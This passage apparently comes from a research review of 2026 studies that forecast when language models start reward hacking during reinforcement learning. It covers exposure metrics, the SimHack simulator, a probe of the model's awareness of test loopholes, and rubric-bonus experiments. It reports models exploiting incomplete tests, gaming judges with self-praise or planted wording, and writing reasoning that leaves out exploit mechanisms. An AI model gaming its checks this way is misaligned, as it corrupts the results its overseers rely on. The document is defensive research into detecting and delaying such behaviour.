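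The fourth forecast failed for an instructive reason. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 per cent of the time, but it was already accepting 26 per cent of the model's answers overall. The training method is the one Wu and Tang used, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The signal for a pattern that the judge accepts at rate *a*, in a group with an average rate *q*, is therefore proportional to

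(*a* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

A pattern that does only slightly better than average gets almost no reinforcement, however often it appears. This also explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On easy problems, the judges accepted more than 60 per cent of answers anyway, so even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not take over.

The same formula shows why exposure cannot predict later takeovers. At the start of the example run, *q* was about 0.22, which gives a signal of 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B. Once A fills most of the answers, *q* approaches A's acceptance rate of 0.69, so A's signal falls to zero while B's is still about 0.4. B took over at step 170, although its exposure at the start was below that of any pattern the model exploited in the main runs. A second pattern reached onset in six of the researchers' runs, and each time the judge accepted it more often than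 the first. In another run, the pattern the judge accepted more often had disappeared from the model's answers by then, and the first one remained dominant. The judge's error rates therefore indicate which patterns could take over second, but not whether the model will still be producing them.

Exposure helped predict whether exploitation would happen at all. Of the 21 main runs on hard problems with planted patterns, 13 had a pattern with an exposure of at least 1.92. Exploitation occurred in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other eight. The researchers chose this threshold from the data, but it also correctly predicted the outcome of eight of nine runs with three held-out judges.

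All this depended on planting the behaviour first. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model followed any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, and the unplanted control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on data that included examples of the patterns. These examples made up about a quarter of the data in the main runs and 3 to 4 per cent in the runs with two patterns. Real training data could contain that much by accident, and they cite *Countdown-Code*, which found that about 1 per cent is enough for an exploit to resurface in reinforcement learning.

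Very rare behaviours are hard to measure. In one approach, described in EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits and use the copy's reasoning to start the original's answers. This makes exploits common enough to count, and the researchers then correct for how unlikely the original model was to begin that way. Early in training, the method still underestimated the true rates by orders of magnitude, so an exposure calculated from its estimates would be too low by the same factor.

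### When the exploit dominates

Lyu and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, while Deng and colleagues varied settings such as the order of the problems and the learning rate. Deng and colleagues defined the onset as the first step where at least half of all attempts were exploits, and found that a higher starting rate does not reliably bring it forward. This is compatible with the exposure result, because exposure compares patterns that compete within a single run, where everything else is equal, while Deng and colleagues compared runs that differed in several ways. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues that exploitation depends on the dynamics of training as well as on badly specified rewards.

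Their forecasting tool, SimHack, replaces the model with a table. For each training problem, the table holds three probabilities: that an attempt is correct, that it is an exploit, and that it is anything else. At every simulated step, the program draws attempts for the scheduled problems from these probabilities. It scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem, as the real training method does, and then updates the table:

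Δ (next) = (1 + η*A*) × Δ + η*b*

Δ is how far training has shifted the log-odds of an exploit (or of a correct answer) on a given problem, and η follows the learning rate. *A* and *b* depend on the attempts just drawn. *A* strengthens or weakens existing shifts, and *b* adds new ones, including on problems outside the batch. The full version also smooths the updates over time.

Log-odds help to explain why takeovers look sudden. Suppose exploits start at 0.1 per cent of attempts and training raises their log-odds by 0.1 at every step. Their share reaches 1 per cent after 23 steps, 10 per cent after 47 and 50 per cent after 69. The training pressure is constant, but a plot of the exploit rate would look flat for more than half that time.

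To test the simulator, Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten of their 325 runs. The ten runs all used the same recipe and a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then ran 100 simulations for each of eight recipes to forecast the results for a model with 4 billion parameters. They also trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. As a baseline, they split each set of ten runs randomly in half and used one half to forecast the other, repeating this 100 times.

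| | Forecast from five real runs | Forecast from SimHack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the median onset | 23.5% | 11.3% |
| Loss for early onsets (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The simulator forecast the median onset better than five real runs of the same recipe did, because identical runs differ a great deal. The medians of two sets of five real runs were typically 23.5 per cent apart, whereas a hundred simulations average out most of that scatter. A forecast of the median can therefore be good even when a forecast of any single run is poor. A developer who wants to stop before an exploit dominates cares most about the runs that reach onset earliest. The middle row of the table scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, and here the simulator was barely better than the five real runs.

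For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both methods had zero error. Deng and colleagues use the last step as the score for any run that never reaches one half, so probably neither the real nor the simulated runs reached it. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9 per cent for the simulator and 26.9 per cent for the real runs, and the comparison changes little.

The method saves considerable computing time. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model takes about 49. But the simulator also needs the starting probabilities for every problem, which Deng and colleagues estimated from about a million attempts (1,024 at each of 992 problems).

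They then used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orders meant to delay exploitation, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained real models on them. On average, exploitation began 96.6 per cent later than with four ordinary orders, and the models wrote slightly more correct code before it began. Choosing an order this way only requires the simulator to rank recipes correctly, which it does better than it predicts the early onsets.

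### Probing a model before it exploits

Both of those forecasts are made before training starts. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang looked for a precursor signal during training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses, and kept a complete set aside to measure the true score. They counted a program as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

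At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same ready-made exploits. They asked it whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a specific way for it to pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The probe score, called PRIME, is the share of programs for which all three replies earned at least 4.

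The probe score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before the exploitation rate reached 25 per cent and stayed there for two evaluations in a row (at about step 164). The researchers describe the 0.35 threshold as descriptive and did not fix it as an alarm in advance. They also sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their current exploitation rate and probe score, and looked at the exploitation rate 20 steps later.

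| Exploitation now | Later rate, low probe score | Later rate, middle probe score | Later rate, high probe score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5 to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15 to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that showed almost no exploitation but had a high probe score exploited the tests 37 per cent of the time, on average, 20 steps later. That is higher than the later rate for checkpoints that started at 15 to 30 per cent but had a low score.

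The training step alone might predict later exploitation almost as well as the probe score does. Both the score and the exploitation rate rise during training, so among checkpoints with little exploitation, those with higher scores probably come from later in the run. Beigi and colleagues control for the current exploitation rate but not for the step, so they don't rule out this simpler explanation. The entropy forecast for grokking has the same gap.

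Another of their experiments suggests that the probe score tracks more than training time. At step 180, they made copies of the model and continued training them with different rewards. In the copy that received random rewards, the score fell from 0.74 back to about 0.15 over the next 70 steps. In a copy that switched to the complete tests, exploitation dropped from 40 per cent to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent, but the probe score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed tests, and exploitation returned to its onset level in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

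This is good evidence that the score picks up something the exploitation rate misses. It is also a false alarm lasting 80 steps, since the score stayed high and exploits did not take over. The score seems to reflect whether the model can work out how to exploit the tests, so a forecaster also needs to know whether exploiting them is still rewarded.

The model's replies gave some warning of which exploit would come next. When Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three weaknesses, the model moved to the remaining one, and its answers about that weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before it began to exploit it more. The model's written reasoning was less complete, omitting about a third of the exploit mechanisms it could describe when asked.

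The score was less reliable at predicting how much a model would exploit the tests. An instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters had the highest score in the comparison, 0.82, but exploited the tests less than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed this behaviour.

### Where a takeover begins

The three experiments use different definitions of onset, which changes the lead time of any warning. In the earlier example, exploits start at 0.1 per cent and their log-odds rise by 0.1 per step. The exploit rate has risen by five percentage points by about step 40, and it reaches 25 per cent at step 58 and one half at step 69. A warning at step 30 would have a lead of 10, 28 or 39 steps, depending on the definition. If the log-odds rose at a fifth of that speed, the three onsets would span nearly 150 steps.

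In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions. One judge scored the answers against a written list of criteria, and a second added a bonus whenever an answer had a planted feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The researchers kept the two scores separate, so they could measure how much of the reward came from the bonus.

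They counted an onset only when the gap between the total and the clean score was large enough and a large enough share of high-scoring answers had the planted feature. They tried three thresholds for the gap and four for the share, which gave 12 definitions, and used the most common onset date as the reference.

| Task and planted feature | Most common onset | Range over the 12 definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
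| Health, friendly closing tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

The definition of onset hardly matters for the particular words in health answers, because the share of high-scoring answers that used them rose sharply, from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps. The fixed format spread gradually, and its smoothed share took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected that pace. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model found the format hard to produce, because when asked for it outright, the model succeeded in only 66 per cent of attempts, against at least 95 per cent for the other features. Giving a single onset step for such a gradual change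 implies more precision than the data support.

In two other settings, the model never exploited the bonus during the run. The researchers suspect the planted features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover, which fits the low exposures in the study by Lyu and colleagues.

The order of the onsets was partly visible in the first 60 steps, before any of the six had occurred. Wang and colleagues compared how often the planted feature appeared in good and poor answers during those steps. Features that appeared more often in poor answers tended to take over later. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between this measure and the onset is about −0.83. The researchers found the pattern after the fact, and six runs are too few to make a forecasting rule, but the pattern could be tested on new runs.

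They also tested whether an observer without the clean scores could work out from the training logs when the onsets occurred. An AI agent that chose which checkpoints to inspect placed the onset inside the range in four of the six runs and five or six steps too early in the other two. A fixed monitor that sampled 16 evenly spaced checkpoints missed three runs altogether. Both used complete logs, so they could identify which checkpoint developers should return to but gave no advance warning.

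### Known loopholes and small models

In all these studies, the researchers knew the loopholes in advance or had planted them. The main results from 2026 come from models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all trained with the same kind of method. It is unclear whether larger models would be easier or harder to forecast. In Beigi and colleagues' study, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up exploiting the tests in 8 per cent of attempts, one with 7 billion in 48 per cent and one with 14 billion in 65 per cent. The type of model matters too. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found that a tendency to exploit spread across problems much more readily in OpenAI's gpt-oss models than in the Qwen 3 models it tested first.

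None of the three forecasts would work, as they stand, for a loophole that nobody has listed. Exposure counts how often the model produces a pattern, so it needs a detector for that pattern. SimHack would group an unrecognised exploit with ordinary failures, and the runs used to fit it must already contain the exploit it forecasts. The probe needs ready-made examples to show the model. Its questions could be asked about any program, so it might still reveal a new exploit if the examples happened to include one, but Beigi and colleagues tested it only on weaknesses they already knew.
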